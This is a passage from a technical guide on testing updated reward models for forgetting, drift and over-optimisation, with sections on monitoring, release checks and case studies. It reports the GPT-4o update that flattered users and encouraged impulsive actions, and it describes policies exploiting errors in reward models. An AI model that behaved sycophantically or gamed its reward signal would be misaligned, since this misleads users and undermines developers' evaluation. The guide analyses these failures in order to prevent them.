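*HPSv3++* suggests that spread shows how familiar a reward model is with a kind of material. The update with projected gradients doubled the average spread on images from the newly covered generator, Qwen-Image, but raised it by only about 3% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the original model already covered. If spread rises as a model learns to distinguish images, a fall in spread on old material might mean that the model is forgetting how to distinguish those images.

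The researchers also trained the model on unlabelled images to change the spread of its scores. Reducing the spread lowered accuracy on the old test set from 77.3% to 75.5%, while increasing it left accuracy at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps. The first result is some evidence that spread and accuracy fall together, but forcing scores together may do damage that an ordinary fall in spread wouldn't. The second shows that a model can gain spread without becoming more accurate.

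Other results from the same study weaken the case for spread as a measure of knowledge. The update that slightly raised spread on the old generator's images also slightly lowered accuracy on the old test set. The final model also takes the generator's training stage as an input. When the researchers changed only that input, average spread on the same Stable Diffusion images rose from 0.72 to 1.05, even though the model's weights, and therefore its knowledge, stayed the same.

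A fall in the spread of scores is therefore most useful when it is confined to one kind of response. Suppose the new version's spread is the same as the old version's on everyday chat and mathematics but half as large on refusals. A uniform change of scale can't explain this, so the developer should test refusals with labelled pairs. The update may have damaged the model's judgements of refusals, or the model may have correctly learned that people disagree about them.

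A stable spread doesn't prove that the model has kept a judgement. If an update reverses every ranking of refusals, the spread stays the same while the correlation falls to −1. Spread can also grow as judgements get worse. In one of the sequential training runs by Bhandari and colleagues, the average margin on helpfulness doubled while accuracy fell by ten points.

### Why a large difference doesn't prove damage

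Rank correlation and reward distance detect reversals that spread misses, but they only measure how much the new version differs from the old one, which may have been wrong. If the developer has told annotators to stop rewarding emojis, a successful update should change the ranking of emoji-heavy replies, and a distance of zero on those replies would mean the update had failed.

Suppose the old version's scores correlate at 0.5 with people's true preferences, and the new version's scores correlate at 0.9 with the old ones. The new version's correlation with the true preferences could be anything from 0.07 to 0.83, so the update may have made the reward model much worse or much better. The developer needs human judgements to find out which, and can use the fewest by having people label a random sample of the pairs that the two versions order differently.

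## Tracking slow losses over many updates

A developer who compares each reward model only with the one before it can miss a serious loss that builds up gradually. If the developer accepts any update that lowers accuracy by no more than one point, accuracy on a slice can fall from 80% to 70% over ten updates without failing a test. Calibration can worsen in the same way. If each update widens every margin by 7%, ten updates nearly double the margins, and an assigned probability of 82% becomes 95%.

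Comparing each new version with a fixed earlier version, as well as with the previous one, makes slow losses easier to detect. Suppose consecutive versions disagree on 8% of 1,570 legacy pairs. A loss of one percentage point in accuracy then has only about a 29% chance of being significant at the 5% level. After four such losses, the newest version is four points behind the first, and the same test has about a 99% chance of detecting the difference even if the two versions disagree on 14% of the pairs.

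### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A trial can show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. It measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than five percentage points.

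In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the model before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

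| Each update compared with | Gradual decline: updates approved | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| The previous approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| The first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Every earlier approved version | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

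Models compared only with the previous version lost about seven points over nine updates. Comparing only with the first version prevented that loss but worked badly once the models had improved, because a model could lose most of the gains and still beat the first version. Only comparing with every earlier approved version worked well in both simulations. The version that first trained on a slice of the legacy set, and any later version that was clearly better on it, are therefore sensible references for that slice.

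The stricter policy approves good updates more slowly. When every proposal was a large improvement, it reached the same final sensitivity as the previous-version policy, but its average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% instead of 77.1%.

The policy also limits the expected number of bad updates approved to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. With an unlimited window, the allowance would eventually run out and almost no update could pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic tests in between.

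Such tests control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020). In the 2019 simulations, when the models' relative merits kept changing, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that was never updated. A change in annotation guidelines could cause a similar problem for a reward model, so the developer should rescore the reference versions on the revised labels.

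### Testing again and again on the same pairs

The medical policy tests each update on newly collected data, while a legacy set contains mostly the same pairs every time. If a reward model never gets worse and the developer tests it at the 5% level after each update, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten independent tests and 64% after twenty. The true figures are usually lower because tests on the same pairs are correlated. As when testing many slices, the developer can use a stricter significance level or retest a suspicious result on fresh pairs.

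Reusing the legacy pairs to decide which updates to keep also causes gradual overfitting, even if no version trains on those pairs. Part of each kept update's score is due to luck, so after many rounds the model does better on the legacy pairs than on similar ones.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) show how bad this can get by simulating a developer who tested 50 changes to a classifier on the same 100 cases. The starting model was the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer saw only whether each change passed a significance test at the 10% level, and kept making changes in any direction that passed.

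In 75% of runs, at least one inferior model passed. By the end, the model's AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated a rise of at least 0.02. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it resembles accuracy on preference pairs. These runs were close to a worst case, since the simulated developer was trying to overfit and the test set was tiny. But they show that hiding the detailed scores is not enough protection by itself.

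Feng and colleagues combine pass-or-fail results with an error budget. The simplest budget allows for every sequence of results the developer might see. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, and dividing a 10% budget equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each. This limit is so strict that it blocks many good updates. Their alternative recycles the budget by giving a passing update's share to later tests.

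In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, equal division approved an average of two updates, recycling approved 4.5, and the best method approved 5.5. The best method also required the developer to specify in advance how the model would be updated, and it was less strict when the actual updates stayed close to that plan.

### A sealed reserve and overlapping renewal

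Pass-or-fail results don't show which judgements a reward model has lost. To find out, a developer can divide the legacy set into a working set and a reserve set. The working set gives detailed results after every update. The reserve set stays sealed, preferably with someone outside the training team, who tests the model on it at a few scheduled points and reports only whether it passed.

The reserve set can also reveal overfitting. If the newest version scores 0.5 points below the first on the working set but 2.5 points below it on the reserve set, the working set may understate the loss. With 1,500 pairs in each set and 14% disagreement between the versions, the 2-point gap between these results has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is only weak evidence. With 5,000 pairs in each set, the standard error would be about 0.75 points and the evidence would be fairly strong.

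Once results on the reserve pairs have influenced several decisions, those pairs are no longer an independent check. The developer can then move them to the working set, retire some of the oldest working pairs, and seal a new reserve.

The developer needs to score the same versions on both the old and new sets for at least one round. Suppose version 8 gets 74% on the old set and 71% on the new one. If version 9 gets 70.5% on the new set, it has lost half a point, not three and a half. The developer should also score the first version on the new set, because estimating the total loss by adding up the changes measured on successive sets would also add up their sampling errors.

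### Who Drifted: telling a changed evaluator from a changed product

Developers who update their own reward model usually know when it has changed, but a company that rents a language-model judge through an API may not. If the scores for the company's product fall, the product may have become worse or the provider may have changed the judge.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product with an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labeled items that the current judge keeps rescoring. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed.

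The method runs two monitors. The main one looks for falls in the product's scores, using a cheap judge on every item and a stronger judge on a sample. The other rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every five product items. For each criterion, such as helpfulness, it computes a gap statistic from the judge's score y and the human label h, both between 0 and 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

If the judge agrees with the label, g is 0.5. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole anchor set, and the average of g becomes the baseline, q. The baseline accounts for a judge that has always been stricter or more lenient than people.

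The monitor then places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has changed. Each bet starts with a wealth of 1. To test whether the judge has become harsher, the monitor multiplies its wealth after each anchor by:

1 + λ(q − g)

The stake λ can depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, so no choice of stakes wins on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1% chance that the wealth ever reaches 100, however often anyone checks. A second bet with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

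Five criteria with two directions each make ten bets. Li allows a total false-alarm rate of 10%, so each bet gets 1%, and the alarm threshold is 100. In general, the threshold is 2R/α for R criteria and a total false-alarm rate of α.

Suppose q is 0.5 and the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.25 below its human label, so g is 0.375. With λ at 2, the largest stake that can't make the wealth negative, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.125 = 1.25. The wealth passes 100 after 21 anchors, or about 105 product items. Real scores are noisier, but when Li lowered a judge's scores by 0.25 and added noise, the median delay was similar, at 120 items.

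The attribution rule uses the times of the two alarms and a waiting period called the guard window. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the rule attributes the change to the product. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the main alarm within the guard window, the rule attributes the change to the judge. For example, if the main alarm comes at item 700 and the anchor alarm at item 800, the rule attributes the change to the product with a guard window of 50 items, but to the judge with a window of 300.

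### How well the method worked

Li tested this on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated assistant responses, and TL;DR, a dataset of rated summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, with the change at item 300. The main configuration used 200 anchors. One real change replaced the original judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The other gave the original judge a stricter prompt.

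The method detected the version change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. It never attributed the change to the product, but this result is weaker than it seems because a more lenient judge raises scores and the main monitor checks only for drops. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors, rescored one at a time after every 20 items, the method detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

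The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores. Half of these runs also included a real drop in product quality, and Li counts a verdict of "judge" as correct for those runs too.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2: judge change identified | TL;DR: judge change identified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

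The verdict therefore means that the company can't trust the main alarm until it has dealt with the change in the judge. It doesn't show that the product is healthy.

Li also compared the betting method with a rolling z-test and Page–Hinkley on the same anchor scores. The z-test compares recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new anchor. Page–Hinkley is a classical method that adds up small deviations, and Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams.

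| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams: HelpSteer2, TL;DR | Version change detected: HelpSteer2, TL;DR | Stricter prompt detected: HelpSteer2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The betting method's 97% detection rate for the version change conflicts with the 60 of 60 reported elsewhere in the paper, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change and so don't count as detections here. The z-test raised 16 such early alarms on HelpSteer2.

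These are strong results for the two real changes tested. But the runs on each dataset reuse the same roughly 1,500 items, so the 60 successes are not evidence about 60 different judge updates.

### Using anchors with a reward model

A developer with a reward model's weights can score every anchor at each update rather than a sample. Li's gap statistic needs adapting because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. The developer can instead compare predicted preference probabilities with human votes on anchor pairs.

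Scoring every anchor shows exactly how the model changed on those anchors, but it remains uncertain whether the model changed in the same way on similar pairs. Rescoring the same anchors after the next update doesn't provide independent evidence, so multiplying bets on them round after round would count the same chance effects many times.

The developer can avoid this by betting on freshly labelled pairs. In each round, annotators label random pairs on which the newest version and a fixed reference version disagree. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 when annotators side with the reference and by 0.8 when they side with the new version. If annotators side with the reference 62.5% of the time, the wealth will typically reach 20 after about 100 labels. If no new version is worse than the reference, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The developer can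 check the wealth after every label, and carrying it over to the next update lets evidence of a slow loss accumulate.

Separating evaluator change from policy change is also easier with the weights. The developer can score stored responses from the old and new policies with both reward models, subtracting the score of a fixed reference response to each prompt to remove the arbitrary zero point:

| | Old policy's responses | New policy's responses |
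|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| New reward model | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The average reward rose from 1.0 to 1.6, but most of the rise comes from the new reward model rather than a better policy, because the new model gives 1.4 to the old policy's unchanged responses.

### Simpler charts

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, suggest two simpler checks for a language-model judge. One is a control chart of its errors, such as a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. For a reward model, the developer can keep a running total of lost accuracy. After each update, they add the new loss, subtract a small allowance, and reset the total to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of half a point and an alarm at three points, a steady loss of one point per update triggers the alarm after six updates.

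If the allowance is zero, the total is the fall from the best accuracy so far, so it has the same upward bias as the forgetting measure. The developer therefore has to set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for noise. A chart with only one point per update has little data, so it is more useful for evaluators that developers update every few training steps.

The other check is rank drift, measured with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of anchor pairs that two versions put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If each update independently reverses 1% of pairs, tau between consecutive versions stays at 0.98, but tau between the first version and the eleventh falls to about 0.82. The developer should therefore also calculate tau against a fixed version. Like other measures of agreement between versions, tau doesn't show whether a change is damage or improvement.

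### Failures that fixed anchors can't reveal

Fixed anchors can't show that an evaluator fails on kinds of response they don't include. A reward model might score every anchor exactly as before but badly overrate a style of answer that a new policy has started to produce. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this kind of problem, in which a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it evaluates have changed. Li's anchor monitor would correctly show that the judge itself hadn't changed.

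Anchors can also miss a change in only one subject, because Li pools all subjects so that each bet has enough data. Like the legacy set, the anchors need relabelling when people's standards change.

New kinds of response need new human labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing each new policy or time period with about 50 to 200 human labels. They used one policy's responses to fit a conversion from a cheap judge's scores to a stronger evaluator's, then checked it on other policies. It worked for three ordinary policies but overestimated the scores of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on average. The stronger evaluator was GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment shows that an audit can catch this failure but not how many human labels it would take.

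Netflix reviews its judges of recommendation explanations every week during tests. Kong and colleagues describe a sample of about 300 explanations, weighted towards newer titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority rating counts as the correct answer. An alert goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater, either on the whole sample or on new titles alone.

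No alert went off in the five-week test, but the reviewers found problems that the agreement scores hadn't shown. For example, some explanations compared stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

The alert could also miss a slow loss. If three raters score 90%, 84% and 78%, their average is 84% and the standard deviation is six points, so the judge can fall to 72% without an alert. A standard deviation estimated from three people is very imprecise, too. A developer using this kind of review for a reward model should therefore score a fixed earlier version on the same weekly sample. This needs no extra labels and would show a gradual decline much sooner.

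## Deciding whether an updated reward model may train a policy

An updated reward model can compare well with every earlier version and still train a bad policy, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, the policy's score on a fixed reward model usually keeps rising, while its quality by human standards rises for a time and then often falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A release check therefore has to test a policy trained with the updated reward model, as well as measure the reward model's forgetting and calibration loss.

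### Four rounds of simulated training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the full cycle for four update rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one in place of human judges. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the policy for 6,000 steps. They could score every policy with the 7-billion-parameter model, so they could tell when training stopped helping.

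The study compared three choices of training data: the newest round of comparisons only, all rounds, and an equal-sized sample drawn from all rounds. In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero at that distance with all three approaches. Training on all rounds did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

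By then, keeping all the data meant training on four times as many comparisons. With the same number of comparisons, mixing rounds was only slightly better than using the newest round alone. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from having more data rather than from including older rounds.

The experiment provides little evidence about forgetting. Every reward model started from the same base weights, so the newest-only version had never learned the earlier comparisons and couldn't forget them. The algorithm also reuses the same instructions in every round, so no subject drops out of the data, and the simulated judge's standards stay fixed. Wolf and colleagues don't report accuracy on earlier batches. Their results support cumulative retraining for getting better policies, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much a fine-tuned reward model would forget.

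More importantly for a release decision, they found that when each round continued from the previous round's policy, over-optimised policies were hard to repair and the judge's average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice. A developer should therefore store the original policy and never continue from one trained with a rejected reward model.

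Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of scores from the small reward models and the large judge, since two averages can agree even if the highest scores don't. They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

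The similarity of two scores is close to 1 when they are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. If the distributions match, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. In the experiment, MMD rose again as policies moved far from their starting point, fastest in the first round.

MMD ignores which response got which score, though. If one version scores three responses −1, 0 and 1 and another scores them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical although the ranking is reversed. In the final round, MMD stayed low for reward models trained on only the newest data, yet they produced worse policies than reward models trained on all the data. Rank correlation within each prompt is a better way to compare two versions on the same responses.

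### Version 12 of Meta's chat model

Version 12 of Meta's character chat model shows over-optimisation in a real product. Before each release, the team computed a win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new chat model's reply above the previous model's. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% with the reward model for user traffic, but only 43.7% with the one for internal traffic. Nie and colleagues sometimes describe these as results on two kinds of traffic and sometimes as results from reward models trained on each. Either way, one win rate indicated a large improvement and the other a decline.

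The live test lasted seven days, and such tests typically gave each model about 10% of traffic. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the product, rose by 0.05%. Engagement depth, the average activity among people who used it, fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%.

The team concluded that training had led the chat model to produce responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. It now tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and treats a large divergence between the two signals as a warning sign. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement improved again.

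The case doesn't establish forgetting, because the published results don't show that the reward model had lost an earlier judgement. It might well have passed a test on a legacy set. The 65% limit rests on a single failure among eight public releases, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time. Other developers should therefore treat the limit as a starting point.

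### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and started to reverse it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

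This can happen without any change to the primary reward model. Suppose that model scores an honest reply 1.0 points above a flattering one, while a model of user ratings scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary model and 20% on the user-rating model, the honest reply leads by 0.5 points. With equal weights, the flattering reply leads by 0.25 points. Tests on the primary reward model would show no loss, so the developer has to run the release check on the combined reward that the policy will receive.

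OpenAI also reports that its checks missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and no deployment evaluation measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive reactions and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

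The A/B tests were a weak safeguard here because they partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users liked a reply at the time. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), likewise says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

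### How well tests of a reward model predict the policy

Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) similarly states that reward model benchmarks did not accurately predict how well policies trained with those reward models would perform.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to measure how a reward model's accuracy relates to the quality of the policy it produces. They trained ten reward models, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each, and used each model in turn as a stand-in for true human preferences. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar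 accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

A reward model's accuracy on one subject was a particularly poor predictor of the policy's results on that subject after PPO training. For mathematics, the correlation between the two was 0.61 under best-of-n selection but only 0.15 under PPO. The team suggests that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO training. A reward model can therefore pass on a slice of the legacy set and still produce a policy that does badly on that slice, so the developer has to examine the critical slices again after a trial run.

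Malik and colleagues found a similar division with real benchmarks. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 selection results. But when they trained policies with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. An update that changes the reward model's base model therefore needs a trial run, even if the reward model's accuracy has risen.

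*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of accuracy failing to predict a policy's collapse. It used two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 points on all three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

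On one benchmark, RRM-32B reached 59% of its correct verdicts for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Two reward models are too few to show that poor reasoning caused the collapse, but a developer whose reward model writes critiques can check a sample of its reasons with little extra work.

Some errors also matter less than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses a simplified policy and shows that training generally doesn't favour a response whose score is below the policy's starting average. An error that leaves a bad response below that average is therefore usually harmless. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it and take a long time to find anything better. Accuracy measures that account for these differences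 between errors usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

### Setting limits before testing

The release check runs the tests in order of the resources they need, starting with the least demanding, and stops at a clear failure. The developer should write down the limits on acceptable losses before training the new version, because a loss is easy to excuse once the new version has shown gains elsewhere. Each test should compare the new version with both the previous version and a fixed earlier one, to catch losses that build up over several updates.

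A developer can block an update if a test finds significant evidence of a loss, or approve it only if the test rules out a loss above a certain size. The first rule favours the new version when data is scarce. With 200 pairs and 8% disagreement between the versions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss a true three-point loss more than half the time. For critical slices, the developer should instead require that the 95% upper bound on the loss is below, say, three points. This takes more data, because at the same rate of disagreement the test needs about 550 pairs to give a model with no true loss an 80% chance of passing.

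Some slices also need an absolute minimum accuracy, since even a small loss is unacceptable if accuracy was already too low. *RL-ADA* (2026), which concerns business dialogue agents, suggests requiring a win rate of at least 90% in adversarial tests of tasks such as fraud detection and identity verification, regardless of the agent's overall results.

### Tests on stored comparisons

Slice accuracy should be checked first because the labels already exist and scoring a few thousand pairs takes little computing time. This check detects the loss of a known kind of judgement. The developer can set the largest acceptable loss for each slice by considering how the error would affect a policy trained on the reward model. A one-point loss on humour may be tolerable in exchange for better mathematics, but the same loss on requests for dangerous instructions may not be. Each slice should include some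 pairs in which both responses are fairly good, because Wen and colleagues found that comparisons between top-ranked and middling responses best predicted the results of PPO.

The developer then lists the negative flips, which reveal losses offset by gains elsewhere in the slice. The main drawback is the time people need to read them. The limit on the negative flip rate should reflect the rate that retraining with a new random seed produces. If that alone produces 3% negative flips, a limit of 5% leaves room for ordinary variation.

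Any list of pairs that no version may ever get wrong should contain only pairs with large margins, because a list of 50 pairs that each had a 0.5% chance of flipping would block 22% of harmless updates. Flips that lift a bad response above the policy's average score deserve attention first, since training is likely to reinforce that response.

The calibration test needs individual votes and catches overconfidence that doesn't affect accuracy. A suitable test limits the gap between average confidence and accuracy on each slice, after any routine recalibration. The limit has to allow for noise. At 85% accuracy, 200 votes give a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a three-point limit would fail a perfectly calibrated model nearly a quarter of the time, and a five-point limit would fail it about 5% of the time. If the developer uses only the ranking of responses, a calibration failure needn't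 block the update.

### Tests on new responses

The next step is to score fresh responses from the current policy with both versions of the reward model. This can reveal changes on material outside the legacy set, as well as a narrower spread of scores, which Razin and colleagues linked to slow training. It takes computing time but needs no labels. With 300 prompts and eight responses per prompt from each of two policies, each version scores 4,800 responses.

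If the rank correlation between the old and new versions falls below a set limit, the developer should have people label some of the disagreements rather than reject the new version automatically. For example, the developer might label a random sample of disagreements in any subject where the correlation is at least 0.1 lower than it is between two copies of the old version trained with different seeds. If the new version's scores are uniformly more spread out, the developer also has to adjust the strength of the KL penalty before training a policy.

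For the best-of-n test, the developer samples 16 responses per prompt and selects the one that each version scores highest. Where the selected responses differ, people compare them without knowing which version ranked which first. This catches responses that the new version overrates, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the legacy set. If the versions differ about as often as the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, 1,200 prompts should give about 600 comparisons.

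A sensible requirement is to rule out a human win rate below 45% for the new version's choices. If the two versions are equally good, about 620 comparisons give an 80% chance of passing. At three votes per comparison, that is fewer than 1,900 judgements, which would probably add little to the cost of a contract for human preference data. Lambert says such contracts typically cost about $500,000.

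A reward model can pass this test and still fail under longer training, because best-of-n selection puts only mild pressure on it. Choosing the best of n responses moves the policy by at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16. The first-round policies that Wolf and colleagues trained collapsed at around 200 nats.

### A short trial training run

In the final test, the developer trains two policies from the same starting policy and with the same settings, one using the old reward model and one using the new. The developer should compare them at the same KL distance from the starting policy, since a reward model with larger margins can move the policy faster. Both reward models and people then compare each trained policy's responses with those of the starting policy.

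For the policy trained with the new version, the combination of results suggests where to look for the problem:

| New version's score | Old version's score | People's verdict | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Better | The policy has improved |
| Higher | Lower | Better | The old version is out of date |
| Higher | Lower | Worse | The new version has lost a judgement or has an error that training exploited |
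| Higher | Higher | Worse | Both versions share an error |

Comparing the updated reward model with the old version can't reveal an error they share, so human judgements are essential. For conversations, the developer can use Meta's method, in which people compare two replies at each turn and the conversation continues with one chosen at random, so that neither model alone determines the conversation history.

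Limits for the trial can cover both the reward model's win rate and its difference from the human win rate. Some difference is normal. Before the public launch of Meta's characters, people preferred each new version to the last in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while reward models gave win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%. Distinguishing a human win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 comparisons, so a trial is better at ruling out serious damage than at proving a small gain.

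This test takes the most compute. Even with a tiny policy, Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 processor for four rounds of training, plus 18 hours to score the results with the large judge, for each configuration and random seed. A developer with a much larger policy can run the test on a smaller model from the same family. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which policy size didn't change the shape of the over-optimisation curve.

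A short trial can end before quality starts to fall. The developer can reduce this risk by adding a run with a weaker KL penalty, which takes the policy further from its starting point than the real training will. If people judge that quality falls before the policy reaches the planned distance, the reward model isn't safe to use at that distance. Results also vary between seeds, so a single successful run is weaker evidence than it looks.

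Finally, expert testers should talk to the trial policy at length, and the developer should decide beforehand how their concerns will affect the release. For example, if two testers independently report the same unwanted behaviour, the developer could delay the release until someone has built a test for it. Under that rule, testers' unease about GPT-4o might have led to a sycophancy test before launch.

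### An invented example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a reward model on 20,000 new comparisons mixed with 1,000 randomly chosen earlier ones. The legacy set has 1,800 general pairs and 200 safety pairs, which include both dangerous requests and harmless ones that a policy should answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Slice | Old version correct | New version correct | Change | Negative flips | Positive flips |
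|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,350 of 1,800 | 1,356 of 1,800 | +0.3 points | 60 | 66 |
| Safety | 176 of 200 | 162 of 200 | −7 points | 18 | 4 |
| All pairs | 1,526 of 2,000 | 1,518 of 2,000 | −0.4 points | 78 | 70 |

The overall fall is well within what chance could produce (McNemar z = 0.66). A developer who looked only at this figure would probably approve the update, especially if accuracy on the newest batch had risen by several points.

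On the safety slice, by contrast, 18 of the 22 flips were negative. If the update had done no harm, the chance of at least that many would be about 0.2%. This is below the Bonferroni threshold of 1.7% for the three critical slices the developer had named in advance, so the result is significant. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points. The developer had required evidence that the loss was below three points, so the new version fails.

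Before attributing the loss to the update, the developer checks whether the labeling standards have changed. Annotators relabel all 200 safety pairs under the current guidelines, without seeing the old labels or either version's scores. Six of the new labels reverse the old ones. On the revised labels, the updated version still scores six points lower than the previous version, so an intended change in standards can't explain most of the loss.

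In 14 of the original 18 flips, the new version scores a confident answer about medicines higher than one that mentions a dangerous interaction. This may be because the newest batch contains many comparisons in which annotators preferred direct answers, while the replay sample probably included only about ten safety comparisons, since safety made up just 1% of the earlier data.

Average confidence on the safety slice is 87%, but accuracy on the original labels is 81%. This six-point gap also exceeds the developer's five-point limit. Recalibration could close the gap but wouldn't restore the lost rankings. The developer therefore rejects this version without doing the best-of-n test or the trial run.

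The developer then retrains from the old version's weights with 1,000 additional safety comparisons from earlier training data, including harmless requests. The original 200 legacy pairs have influenced the update's design, so the developer tests the retrained model on a sealed reserve of 600 other safety pairs. The model makes 13 negative and 11 positive flips, a loss of 0.3 points with a 95% upper bound of 1.7. Its general accuracy is still 0.2 points above the old version's.

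| Test of the retrained version | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | Rule out a loss above 1 point | Gain of 0.2 points, upper bound on loss 0.8 |
| Safety accuracy | Rule out a loss above 3 points | Loss of 0.3 points, upper bound 1.7 |
| Negative flips | At most 5% in each slice | 3.2% general, 2.2% safety |
| Calibration on safety | Gap of at most 5 points | 1 point after recalibration |
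| Best-of-16, judged by people | Rule out a win rate below 45% | 53% of 620 comparisons, lower bound 50% |
| Trial policy against the starting policy | Reward model win rate below 65%, at most 10 points above people's | 61% by the new version, 57% by the old, 54% by people |

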